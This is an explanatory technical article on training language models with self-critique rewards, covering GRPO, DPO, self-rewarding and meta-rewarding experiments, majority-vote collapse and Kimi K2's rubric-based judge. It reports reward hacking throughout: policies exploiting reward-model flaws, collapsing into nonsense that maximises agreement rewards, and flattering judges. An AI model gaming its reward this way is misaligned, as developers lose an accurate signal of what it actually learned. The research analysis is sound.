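# Self-critique rewards in reinforcement learning: training a language model on its own judgments while checkable tasks keep the judge accurate

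## What it means for a model in training to grade its own answers

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers apply it after the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and then to imitate a smaller set of example answers. For a mathematics problem, a program can set the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution. No program can do this for a short story. With a self-critique reward, the model in training grades its own stories, and those grades serve as the rewards. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is the best-known model trained partly in this way. Its developers used results from checkable tasks to keep correcting the model's grading during training.

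Under a self-critique reward, the same model is both the policy, which writes the answers, and the judge, which grades them.

### One training step, for two prompts

A training step begins the same way for a maths problem, such as "What is the sum of the first 20 odd numbers?" (the answer is 400), and an open-ended prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper who opens a letter meant for someone else." The policy samples several answers, called rollouts, with enough randomness that they differ. The training described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step.

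A maths rollout earns 1 if its answer ends in 400 and 0 otherwise. This is a verifiable reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists matching against a known answer, running code against tests, and checking constraints such as format as ways to verify an answer. A program could also check a constraint on the story, such as its length, but that wouldn't show whether the story is any good. Suppose for now that a judge has given each story a mark out of ten.

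The update then changes the policy's weights. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the shape that the common algorithms share, here for a whole answer:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, θ the weights, and π_θ(y | x) the probability that the policy assigns to that answer. The gradient term is the direction of weight change that makes y more likely. The advantage A measures how much better y did than an average answer to the same prompt. The update makes y more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

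Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate A. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

With groups of four, and one correct answer to the maths problem, the numbers come out as follows.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
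|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maths: advantage | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Story: judge's mark | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Story: advantage | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean maths reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43. If three of the four answers had been correct, each correct one would have received +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Mroueh shows that with 0/1 rewards the advantage depends only on the share p of correct answers. It is √((1−p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rare. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) deals with this by collecting samples with non-zero advantage until they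 fill a batch.

For the story, a judge that is two marks too generous to every sample does no harm, because group-relative scoring subtracts the mean. Ranking the stories in the wrong order does real harm, since subtracting the mean leaves the order unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences between marks: 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9 produce exactly the same advantages as 8, 7, 7 and 6, although a tenth of a mark may be noise. Lambert describes a related bias on checkable prompts, where questions with nearly uniform results get inflated advantages. He reports a proposal to drop the division, which would weaken the signal from hard questions that only one or two samples get right.

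GRPO also applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. If the best story of the four contains a clumsy paragraph, the update makes that paragraph more likely along with the rest of the story.

### On-policy data and the distance from the starting model

Training data is on-policy if the current or a very recent version of the policy produced it. The algorithms assume on-policy data, but most runs depart from this slightly. In *DeepSeek-R1*, each round of sampling yields 8,192 answers, which the training code splits into 16 batches, so by the time the model trains on the last batch, its weights have been updated fifteen times since it produced those answers. GRPO compensates by computing the ratio of each answer's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones, and it stops rewarding further change once that ratio has moved too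 far in the desired direction.

A second restraint works over the whole run. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually a copy from before the run:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero if both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely have written. Many runs subtract a small multiple of it from the objective as a penalty. Lambert notes that this penalty has become less common with the turn to verifiable rewards, and that many reasoning runs omit it. Moving far from the reference model is less risky with an exact check than with a fallible judge, because the further the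 policy moves, the more chances it has to find answers that the judge overrates. The policy can also move far from its starting point while the KL divergence stays small. DeepSeek replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured distance only from the last replacement.

### Where the story's reward can come from

The traditional source of reward is a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, then freeze its weights while the policy trains. This method is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model needs many comparisons, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models tend to overfit surface features such as length, formatting and the annotators'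 habits.

DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model for general prompts, including creative writing, on 66,000 pairs labeled by its own earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of by human annotators. When the policy trained against this reward model, the reward kept rising while results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the reward's source without improving at what the reward was meant to measure. DeepSeek responded by limiting preference-based rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's last reinforcement learning stage.

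Verifiable rewards are harder to hack, but policies can still hack them. Mroueh cites earlier experiments in which policies hacked checks on output constraints when the KL penalty was weak.

A developer can instead use an outside language model as the grader. Gunjal and colleagues did this with GRPO, using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to score 16 answers per prompt from a much smaller policy, Qwen2.5-7B, against criteria written for each prompt. Compared with training on a plain rating out of ten, their best variant improved results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, which uses medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which uses multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is cleaner evidence because gpt-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers. An outside grader suits a small policy that can learn from a stronger model. A laboratory whose policy is already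 among the strongest models has few better graders available, and an outside grader stays fixed while the policy changes.

The remaining option is for the policy to grade its own answers, and the practical argument for this is that training needs fewer models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes an older pipeline that holds four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts rewards. GRPO removes the value model, and self-grading removes the reward model, along with the work of collecting its data and retraining it. The saving is smaller than the number of models removed suggests, partly because systems such as DeepSeek's already move idle models out of GPU memory between phases. Grading also takes computation: 16 stories form 120 pairs, so a judge that reads each pair in both orders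 must write 240 assessments for one prompt.

The more ambitious argument is that the judge can improve with the policy. A frozen reward model learned from an earlier model's answers, so as the policy's stories become better or just stranger, the reward model has to score writing unlike anything in its training data. A judge that shares the policy's weights changes whenever the policy does, and later training can correct it.

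### The judge may share the policy's mistakes

Because the same weights write the story and judge it, the model may reward its own mistakes. If it has learned that a solemn closing paragraph makes a story profound, it will write such paragraphs and give them high marks, and the training update will make them more frequent. The maths problem has a known answer, 400, that interrupts this cycle, but nothing inside the training loop does so for the story. Self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to overrate its own writing, adds to the problem, although a model and its judge can share a mistake even without it.

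*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports some evidence for this worry on problems with known answers. A model learned from examples both to solve problems and to critique its own solutions. It approved 98.8% of its correct answers, but mainly because it approved nearly everything. It judged only 4% of its answers wrong, when 29% actually were. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct, well-formatted answers made it modestly better at detecting errors. Adding a reward for the critiques themselves raised the share it judged wrong to 21%.

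So the judge does not automatically improve with the policy. In that experiment, most of the gain came from training the judging skill separately, against outcomes the researchers could check. A judge that approves everything is also useless in a GRPO run, because when all the answers receive the same mark, all the advantages are zero.

### How a judge states its verdict

A conventional reward model returns only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score or ranking. Lambert observes that generative reward models tend to score lower than conventional ones on reward-model benchmarks. They are useful for self-grading because the policy is already a language model and needs only a suitable prompt to serve as the judge.

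The judge may grade a single answer or, in a pairwise comparison, decide which of two answers to the same prompt is better. To label its preference pairs, DeepSeek prompted the judge to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it, and then pick one of five labels, from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better". *Reward Engine* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that judges are sensitive to the position and presentation of answers. DeepSeek therefore had the judge compare each pair four times, with the order assigned at random, averaged the results, and discarded pairs whose scores were close.

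A rubric is a written list of criteria for the judge to apply. Gunjal and colleagues define it as a set of criteria c_j, each of which an answer either meets (1) or fails (0), with weights w_j:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A rubric for the lighthouse story might give weight 1.0 to keeping to the brief, 0.7 to an ending that grows out of the events, and 0.3 to an apt title. A story that meets the first two criteria but has a poor title scores 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85. The maths check is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can decide. The researchers also let the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark, which worked better overall than the fixed weighted sum. In tests on pairs of medical answers, rubrics written for the individual prompt helped judges of every size tested pick the better answer, and helped the smaller ones most. In training, a generic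 list applied to all prompts did worse than prompt-specific criteria. Someone still has to decide what belongs on the list for a story. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes systems that train the writer of the rubric along with the policy.

### Three uses of the word "critic"

In methods such as Self-Refine and Reflexion, a model writes a critique of its first attempt and then tries again, with no change to its weights. The benefit of the critique is disputed. *Reward Engine* cites work by Stechly and colleagues showing that simply prompting the model again can account for gains credited to critique.

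With a self-critique reward, the model's criticism of its answers produces a score or ranking, which training uses to update the model's weights. Training does not revise the answers being judged, so only later answers benefit.

The oldest use of "critic" in reinforcement learning is for the value network. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from which GRPO is derived, trains an additional network to predict, at each token of an unfinished answer, the reward that the answer will eventually earn. PPO uses this prediction as the baseline for calculating the advantage. The network has no standard of quality of its own, because it learns to predict whatever the reward source awards. GRPO uses the group average as its baseline instead, so it doesn't need this network, which is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. Kimi's report uses "critic" for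 the judge, so a run that has no critic in the PPO sense can still depend on one in Kimi's sense.

### What a builder has to decide

A developer who trains a model on its own judgments must first decide whether those judgments are enough, as researchers assumed in early work on self-rewarding models, or whether outside results must correct them. Correcting the judge requires a full procedure for ranking answers and updating both the policy and the judge, for which Kimi K2 is the published example, and a way to turn checked answers into training examples for the judge. The developer must also choose whether the policy and judge share one set of weights. The approach rests on the assumption that a judge corrected on maths and code also becomes a better judge of stories, which the developer has to test. The developer also has to measure how far the judge favours its own writing and decide which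 signs of a self-reinforcing error should stop the run.

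## Self-rewarding language models, which train on their own verdicts alone

In the simplest version of the loop, nothing corrects the judge once training on its verdicts begins. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on its own answers, using scores it had given them. They wanted the judge to improve along with the policy, beyond the level of the human preferences it started from.

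### Two rounds of training on self-assigned marks

Some human judgment went in at the start. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had also ranked alternative answers. They added 1,630 examples of grading. To make these, a version of the model trained only on the 3,200 answers wrote a short justification and a mark for ranked answers, and the researchers kept the gradings whose order agreed with the human ranking. The result, called M1, could answer and judge. Each later round then had five steps:

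1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of eight examples.
2. The model in training samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model marks each answer out of five, three times over, and the average counts. Its instructions award one point each for relevance, for covering a substantial part of the question, for usefulness, for clear and well-organised writing, and for expert quality.
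4. The answers with the highest and lowest marks form a preference pair. If the marks are equal, the researchers drop the pair.
5. The model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model.

For a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

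Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β (0.1 in this experiment) sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference model. The loss falls as the model favours the winner over the loser more strongly than the reference model does. The pairs stay fixed for a whole round, unlike in GRPO, so a change in the judge takes effect only in the next round.

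The first of Yuan and colleagues' three iterations was the supervised fine-tuning that produced M1. The other two were rounds of DPO, on 3,964 and 6,942 preference pairs.

| | Seed answers only | M1: seed answers and gradings | M2: first DPO round | M3: second DPO round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
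| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Pairs judged in the same order as by people | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. It also compared the models directly on 256 prompts, where M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favoured the later models. But answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and both human and model judges tend to prefer longer answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain, and their experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of better quality.

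Little of the gain in judging came from self-training. Agreement with people rose by 13.6 points when the model learned from the human-filtered gradings, and by 3 points over the two rounds of self-training. The test set has 541 examples and an average of 2.85 answers per prompt, so it probably covers about 190 prompts, which is few for detecting changes of one or two points. M3 did slightly worse than M2 on one measure, how often an answer with a perfect mark was also the one people ranked highest.

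When the researchers left out the seed gradings, the model's marks mostly converged on 4. Most pairs were tied and had to be dropped, which left only 541 and 429 pairs for the two rounds. The wording of the judge's instructions also had a large effect. With the same model, agreement with people was 65.1% when the prompt told the judge to add up points, but 26.6% when it described five levels of quality instead.

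Self-training did little for mathematics and logical reasoning. Accuracy fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a trivia set. The researchers note that their prompts had little to do with such tasks.

The model's own judgments supplied the rewards, but the researchers used verdicts from Anthropic's Claude 2 to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, Claude 2 compared the latest answers with the previous ones on 253 validation prompts. This outside check limits what a builder can conclude from these results.

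### Why judging one's own answers can add information

The model wrote all four answers, so choosing among them can't teach it a fact it has never met. Choosing can still help if the model recognises a good answer more reliably than it produces one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

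J(f) is the average quality of model f's answers, for instance their accuracy. The judge g gives each answer a score û_g, and the function w turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The gap is how much this filtering improves average quality, before any training. In self-judging, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right and, when judging them, approves 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It approves 28 right and 24 wrong answers, so the approved set is 54% correct, a gap of 14 points over the full set. If it approved right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero. The judge in *Stepwise Think-Critique* approved nearly every answer, so keeping only the approved ones would have raised accuracy only from 71% to about 73%.

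Song and colleagues measured the gap for models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per question. On school and competition maths, the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B and the older Llama-2 7B, had no positive gap with nearly all ways of asking for a verdict. Larger models had one, and with some ways of asking, the share of the remaining error that filtering removed grew steadily with pre-training compute. When the researchers paired different models as policy and judge, a stronger judge widened the gap, but a stronger policy narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot. The gap may therefore not widen for a self-judging model that improves in both roles.

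On trivia questions the gap stayed below one point at every size, even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% of them correctly. If a model hasn't learned who wrote a book, it can't check the name it has guessed. On 4×4 sudoku puzzles only the largest models benefited, even though checking a completed grid is far easier than filling it in. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. Filtering added nothing for Qwen-2 7B and smaller models, which couldn't check the grids well enough to benefit.

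Nobody can compute J directly for a story, so a developer has to estimate it by asking readers. The agreement with human rankings that Yuan and colleagues found is encouraging for general requests, but humans, not the model, wrote the ranked answers.

The gap also shrank when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on the answers the models had approved. On GSM8K, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Training had removed the errors that the judge could detect and kept those it approved. Part of the first round's apparent progress came from the 7B and 14B models learning to put their answers in the required format, which had nothing to do with judgment.

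Meanwhile the answers became less varied. Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct, rose with training for small k and fell for large k. So the models had become more reliable on their usual answers but had lost some correct answers that they used to produce occasionally. The researchers suggest that the judge fails to recognise rare correct answers and that training then removes them.

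### A third role that grades the gradings

In the self-rewarding procedure, the judge gets no training of its own after M1. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds judge training without outside data. It gives the model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two of the model's gradings of the same answer and judges which is more accurate.

Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the seed gradings from the earlier work. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer eleven times. For each prompt, the researchers selected the answer whose marks varied most, since this variation indicated the most uncertainty in the judging. The meta-judge compared that answer's gradings two at a time, in both orders, and the results gave each grading an Elo score, a rating computed from wins and losses as in chess. The gradings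 with the highest and lowest scores formed a DPO pair for training the judge. Pairs of answers trained the policy as before, except that, to limit length, the winner was the shortest of the answers with marks near the top and the loser was the longest of those near the bottom.

On AlpacaEval 2, with a statistical correction for length, the win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. A self-rewarding run with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the model scored 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it. That difference could be chance, since the confidence intervals extend about two points either way. Answer length barely changed, which makes the improvement more convincing than the one in the original experiment.

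The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. The researchers collected 170 pairs of answers on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer it saw first. The original Llama model agreed with GPT-4 on 56.0% of them and the final model on 57.4%, a difference of two or three pairs. The run without a meta-judge ended at 53.0%, so training with the meta-judge may have prevented some decline. In a second test, each model picked what it judged the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 checked the choice. Both runs finished at about 64.5% agreement. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last through later rounds.

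The meta-judge also deteriorated quickly. Before training, it chose the grading with the higher mark in 63% of comparisons, and after one round it did so in 98%. When two gradings gave the same mark, the rate at which it chose the first one rose from 48% to 88%. The judge learned from these choices to give higher marks, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to separate good answers from better ones. Only the first two rounds trained the judge, and by the third, position bias had blocked further improvement.

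A meta-judge can make gradings more consistent with the written criteria, but it can't detect that a generous reading of those criteria is wrong if the same weights produce both the reading and the check. An outside judge isn't always better. Replacing the self-judge with Starling-RM-34B, a reward model four times the size of the policy, lowered the first-round win rate from 27.9% to 24.6%, perhaps because that model favoured long answers.

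In process-based self-rewarding, a model judges each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole. This can locate an error more precisely, but it doesn't help if the model has learned a rule of algebra wrongly, because the judge will approve every step that applies that rule.

### Rewards from agreement

Other methods look for agreement among several signals from the same model. Song and colleagues tried a simple version that kept only answers that passed three differently worded checks. For Qwen-2 72B, this raised the gap to 3.65 points, from 2.5 with the best single check. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, cite related methods that keep rewards consistent from one round to the next, or use consistency to find more reliable preference pairs. Requiring agreement filters out random errors in the judge's verdicts, but not errors that appear in every signal.

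With majority voting, the model needs no judge. It samples many solutions to a maths problem, and every solution that reaches the most common final answer earns a reward of 1. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 solutions per problem, and compared it with training on the correct answers. On two of three training sets, the two methods' peak results on held-out competition problems were about equal. On the third and hardest, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, the self-trained model at first improved as fast as the model trained on correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while the other model kept improving slowly.

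When the decline began, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. This maximized the reward because 32 identical answers always agree.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better engineering could prevent the collapse. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with majority voting and with four confidence rewards, tuning each method separately. Performance rose and then fell with all five methods, though the decline was slow for majority voting and one of the confidence rewards. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, since every additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token produced repetitive text. Even with the most stable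 combination of settings, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

Their explanation is that these rewards sharpen the preferences a model already has. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer to a problem. If training fully optimised the majority-vote reward against a KL penalty of weight β, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

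With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 45% would go to 69%, then 86%, then 94%. A real update moves only part of the way, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the model converges on whichever answer to the odd-numbers problem is most common at the start, whether 400 or 399. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time with a confidence reward, the model's preferred answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right in only three cases.

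How soon a model collapses depends on the model and the amount of data. With majority voting, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while one Qwen model already fine-tuned on reasoning examples stayed accurate throughout. Over 600 steps, Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems but began exploiting the reward on sets of 512 or more. On a small set, the model soon agrees with itself on every problem, and the reward then provides no further training signal.

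Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies, each with a drawback. Stopping training at the peak works well, but finding the peak required a small set of problems with known answers, which is an outside correction. Collecting the model's majority answers once, before training, and keeping them fixed made training stable with similar results, but the judge can then no longer improve. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably, and the model could select those problems itself by how strongly its answers agreed. However, this method leaves out the hard problems, where a developer most wants progress.

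These experiments don't directly test written verdicts on open-ended prompts, which He and colleagues expressly exclude from their analysis. Stories have no final answer to count votes on, and a judge that reads the text can mark down repetition or nonsense, which a vote count can't do. But the reward would still depend only on preferences that the model already has.

### What the 2026 guarantee covers

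Fu and colleagues offer what they call the first rigorous guarantees for self-rewarding models, and their conclusion sounds much more optimistic: repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model. The reward in their analysis, however, is not a written verdict. It is the log-probability of the answer under the current model:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

This is one of the confidence rewards that collapsed in the experiments above, apart from an adjustment for length. Write y* for the answer that the model considers most likely. The main theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model, after T rounds with n samples each, still gives y* a probability of no more than 1 − δ:

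$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y^*_T \mid x) \le 1 - \delta\big] \lesssim \frac{u + v_T}{\gamma \delta \sqrt{n}}, \qquad u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}, \qquad v_T = \left(\frac{\kappa_0}{(1 + \sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}\right)^{1/2}$$

The quantity κ₀ is the average of 1/π₀(y* | x) over prompts, so it is large when the starting model gives its own favourite answer a low probability. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the ideal solution to each round's training objective. It also assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the favourite answer has probability at least c > 0 and a log-probability at least γ > 0 above the runner-up's. The strength of the KL restraint must also suit the sample size.

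Under these conditions, v_T shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which is the basis for the claim that iteration overcomes a bad start. But c is the lowest confidence over all rounds, including the first, so κ₀ is at most 1/c. Therefore v_T never exceeds u, and extra rounds can improve the bound by at most a factor of two, no matter how many there are.

The bound is also weak for long answers. If each token in a 500-token story has a probability of at most 0.9, even the most likely story has a probability of at most 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. The bound would then rule nothing out without something like 10²³ samples per round.

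More fundamentally, the theorem is about the model's confidence, not the quality of its answers. A model that becomes certain that the first 20 odd numbers add up to 399 satisfies it, though the sum is 400. Fu and colleagues prove that the model converges on the answer it already favours. For majority voting, He and colleagues derive much the same convergence and identify it as the cause of collapse whenever the favoured answer is wrong. The two results are compatible, but only Fu and colleagues count convergence itself as success.

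### When uncorrected verdicts may be enough

Another experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to self-critique. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. Two small Qwen models wrote solutions and then, given a second prompt, judged their own solutions right or wrong. The verdict served as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the models found wrong solutions that they judged to be right. Accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. The researchers class this reward as external because the rules of arithmetic determine what is correct, although the model still has to apply them. A version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two judging prompts,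 while the base model succeeded with only one of them.

A model can train for some time on its own uncorrected verdicts if it can tell its better answers from its worse ones. A developer can test this beforehand by measuring, on a sample of prompts with known answers or human rankings, whether the answers the model approves are better than its average answer. If they are, two to four rounds of DPO with length control are reasonable, provided that an independent evaluator compares each new model with the last. Otherwise, self-training can only amplify the model's habits.

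In a long reinforcement learning run on stories or advice, by contrast, the initial gap will probably close early, the judge's scores may drift upward as they did under the meta-judge, and the policy will keep training against whatever errors remain. None of these experiments found an internal signal that reliably repairs a judge in that position, which is the reason to bring in results from tasks that a program can check.

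## Kimi K2's self-critique reward, step by step

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a loop that brings in results from checkable tasks. The model has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for any one token. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), its technical report, describes the loop in less than a page, with about another page of rubrics in an appendix. The report gives the order of the steps, some of what the judge looks for, and the exact objective that trains the policy, but it is much less clear about how the judge itself learns.

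A single reinforcement learning stage includes both checkable prompts, like the earlier maths problem, and open-ended ones, like the lighthouse story. The two kinds have different roles in training.

| | Maths problem | Lighthouse story |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the policy's reward | A program compares the answer with 400 | The judge ranks the answers against rubrics |
| Use in training the judge | The checked answers update the judge | None reported |

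The maths answers train both the policy and the judge. The judge's verdicts on stories are never checked against an outside result. The Kimi Team expects what the judge learns from checkable tasks to carry over to stories, but reports no test of this.

### The judge's first lessons

During supervised fine-tuning, the Kimi Team trained K2 on a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets so that it could already judge between answers when reinforcement learning began. The team doesn't give the size of these datasets or say whether people or models chose the preferred answers.

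This step may matter more than the single sentence about it suggests. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment, most of the judge's improvement came from a small set of human-filtered gradings, and later rounds of self-training added little. If K2 followed the same pattern, much of its ability to judge stories would come from the preference data rather than from the self-critique loop.

Model judgments had also shaped K2's writing before reinforcement learning began. The team generated candidate answers for fine-tuning with its earlier model, K1.5, and with specialised in-house models, then filtered them using language models or human judges. K2 learned to imitate the answers that a judge, perhaps often a model, had approved.

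### One pass through the loop

The Kimi Team's procedure has five steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to a general prompt, such as the request for a lighthouse story.
2. The judge compares the answers two at a time, with rubrics as its guide, and ranks them.
3. The ranking becomes a reward for each answer, and training updates the policy.
4. The policy also answers prompts with verifiable rewards, and the results of the checks train it in the same way.
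5. The checked answers from step 4 update the judge.

The Kimi Team says that it updates the judge continuously during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't give a schedule or show what a training example for the judge looks like. Suppose the policy writes two solutions to the odd-numbers problem, one with the answer 400 and the other with 399. If the judge prefers the second, the program can show that the judge is wrong, and training could then make it more likely to choose the first. Researchers have published several ways to train a judge on checked answers like these, but the team doesn't say which it used.

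The answers in step 5 are on-policy, which avoids the main weakness of a frozen reward model. If K2 begins to make a new kind of convincing algebra mistake, the mistake will turn up among the checked answers and the judge can learn to reject it. K2's training system keeps the answers current by alternating between writing answers and training on the same machines. After each round of training, it sends the new weights to the copies of the model that write answers, which takes less than 30 seconds. Very long tasks are an exception because the system can pause them and finish them in the next round with newer weights.

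Updating the judge with fresh maths and coding results doesn't help with a new mistake that appears only in stories. For instance, the judge might give higher scores to stories told in the second person, and the policy might learn to write them that way. No maths or coding result would contradict those scores.

### What the rubrics demand

The judge uses three sets of rubrics. Core rubrics express what the Kimi Team calls the fundamental values of its assistant, and prescriptive rubrics are rules meant to eliminate reward hacking. The report publishes both of these sets, which are short. The team's data staff also write rubrics for particular kinds of instruction, but the report doesn't reproduce them.

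| Set | Rubric | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Clarity and relevance | Meet the user's intent fully but succinctly, without needless detail or long lists. If the user expects a choice, give one definite answer. |
| Core | Conversational fluency and engagement | Keep the dialogue natural and coherent, offer relevant observations, ask follow-up questions sparingly and suit the tone to the context. |
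| Core | Objective and grounded interaction | Deal with the substance of the request. Don't comment on the request itself or flatter the user. |
| Prescriptive | Initial praise | Don't open with a compliment to the user or the question. |
| Prescriptive | Explicit justification | Don't explain why the answer is good or how it fulfils the request. |

Both prescriptive rules target text that could sway a judge without improving the answer. A closing note on how skilfully a story used the letter as a symbol doesn't make the story better, but a language model may score the story higher because of it. The team doesn't say whether it wrote these rules after seeing the policy produce such text, though their narrowness suggests that it did. Such rules block known exploits, but the policy can still learn new ones.

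The core rubrics mostly concern how a response is written. The Kimi Team wants the reward to cover creativity, depth of reasoning, factuality and safety as well as helpfulness, but none of the published rubrics covers whether a claim is true, a plot holds together or imagery is original. For the lighthouse story, the published rubrics would penalise a flattering introduction and perhaps some padding. Two competent stories without these faults would be nearly tied, and the judge's choice between them would depend on the unpublished rubrics or its own preferences.

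The judge may also let those preferences outweigh a rubric. According to the Kimi Team, developers can make certain rubrics mandatory, but K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors", meaning the preferences it has already learned. Read literally, this lets the model override even a mandatory rubric, though "them" might refer to the rubrics in general, with the mandatory ones exempt. The team doesn't name the mandatory rubrics or report how often the judge overrides one.

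The team presents this freedom as an advantage because it lets the judge adapt as the policy's behaviour changes. A fixed list can become obsolete or give the wrong answer for an unusual request, such as favouring a succinct monologue when the user asked for a deliberately rambling one. But the learned preferences that may override the rubrics are probably close to those that shaped the answers. If K2 has learned to treat solemn closing paragraphs as profound, the judge will favour them, and no published rubric forbids them.

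### A bias towards confident answers

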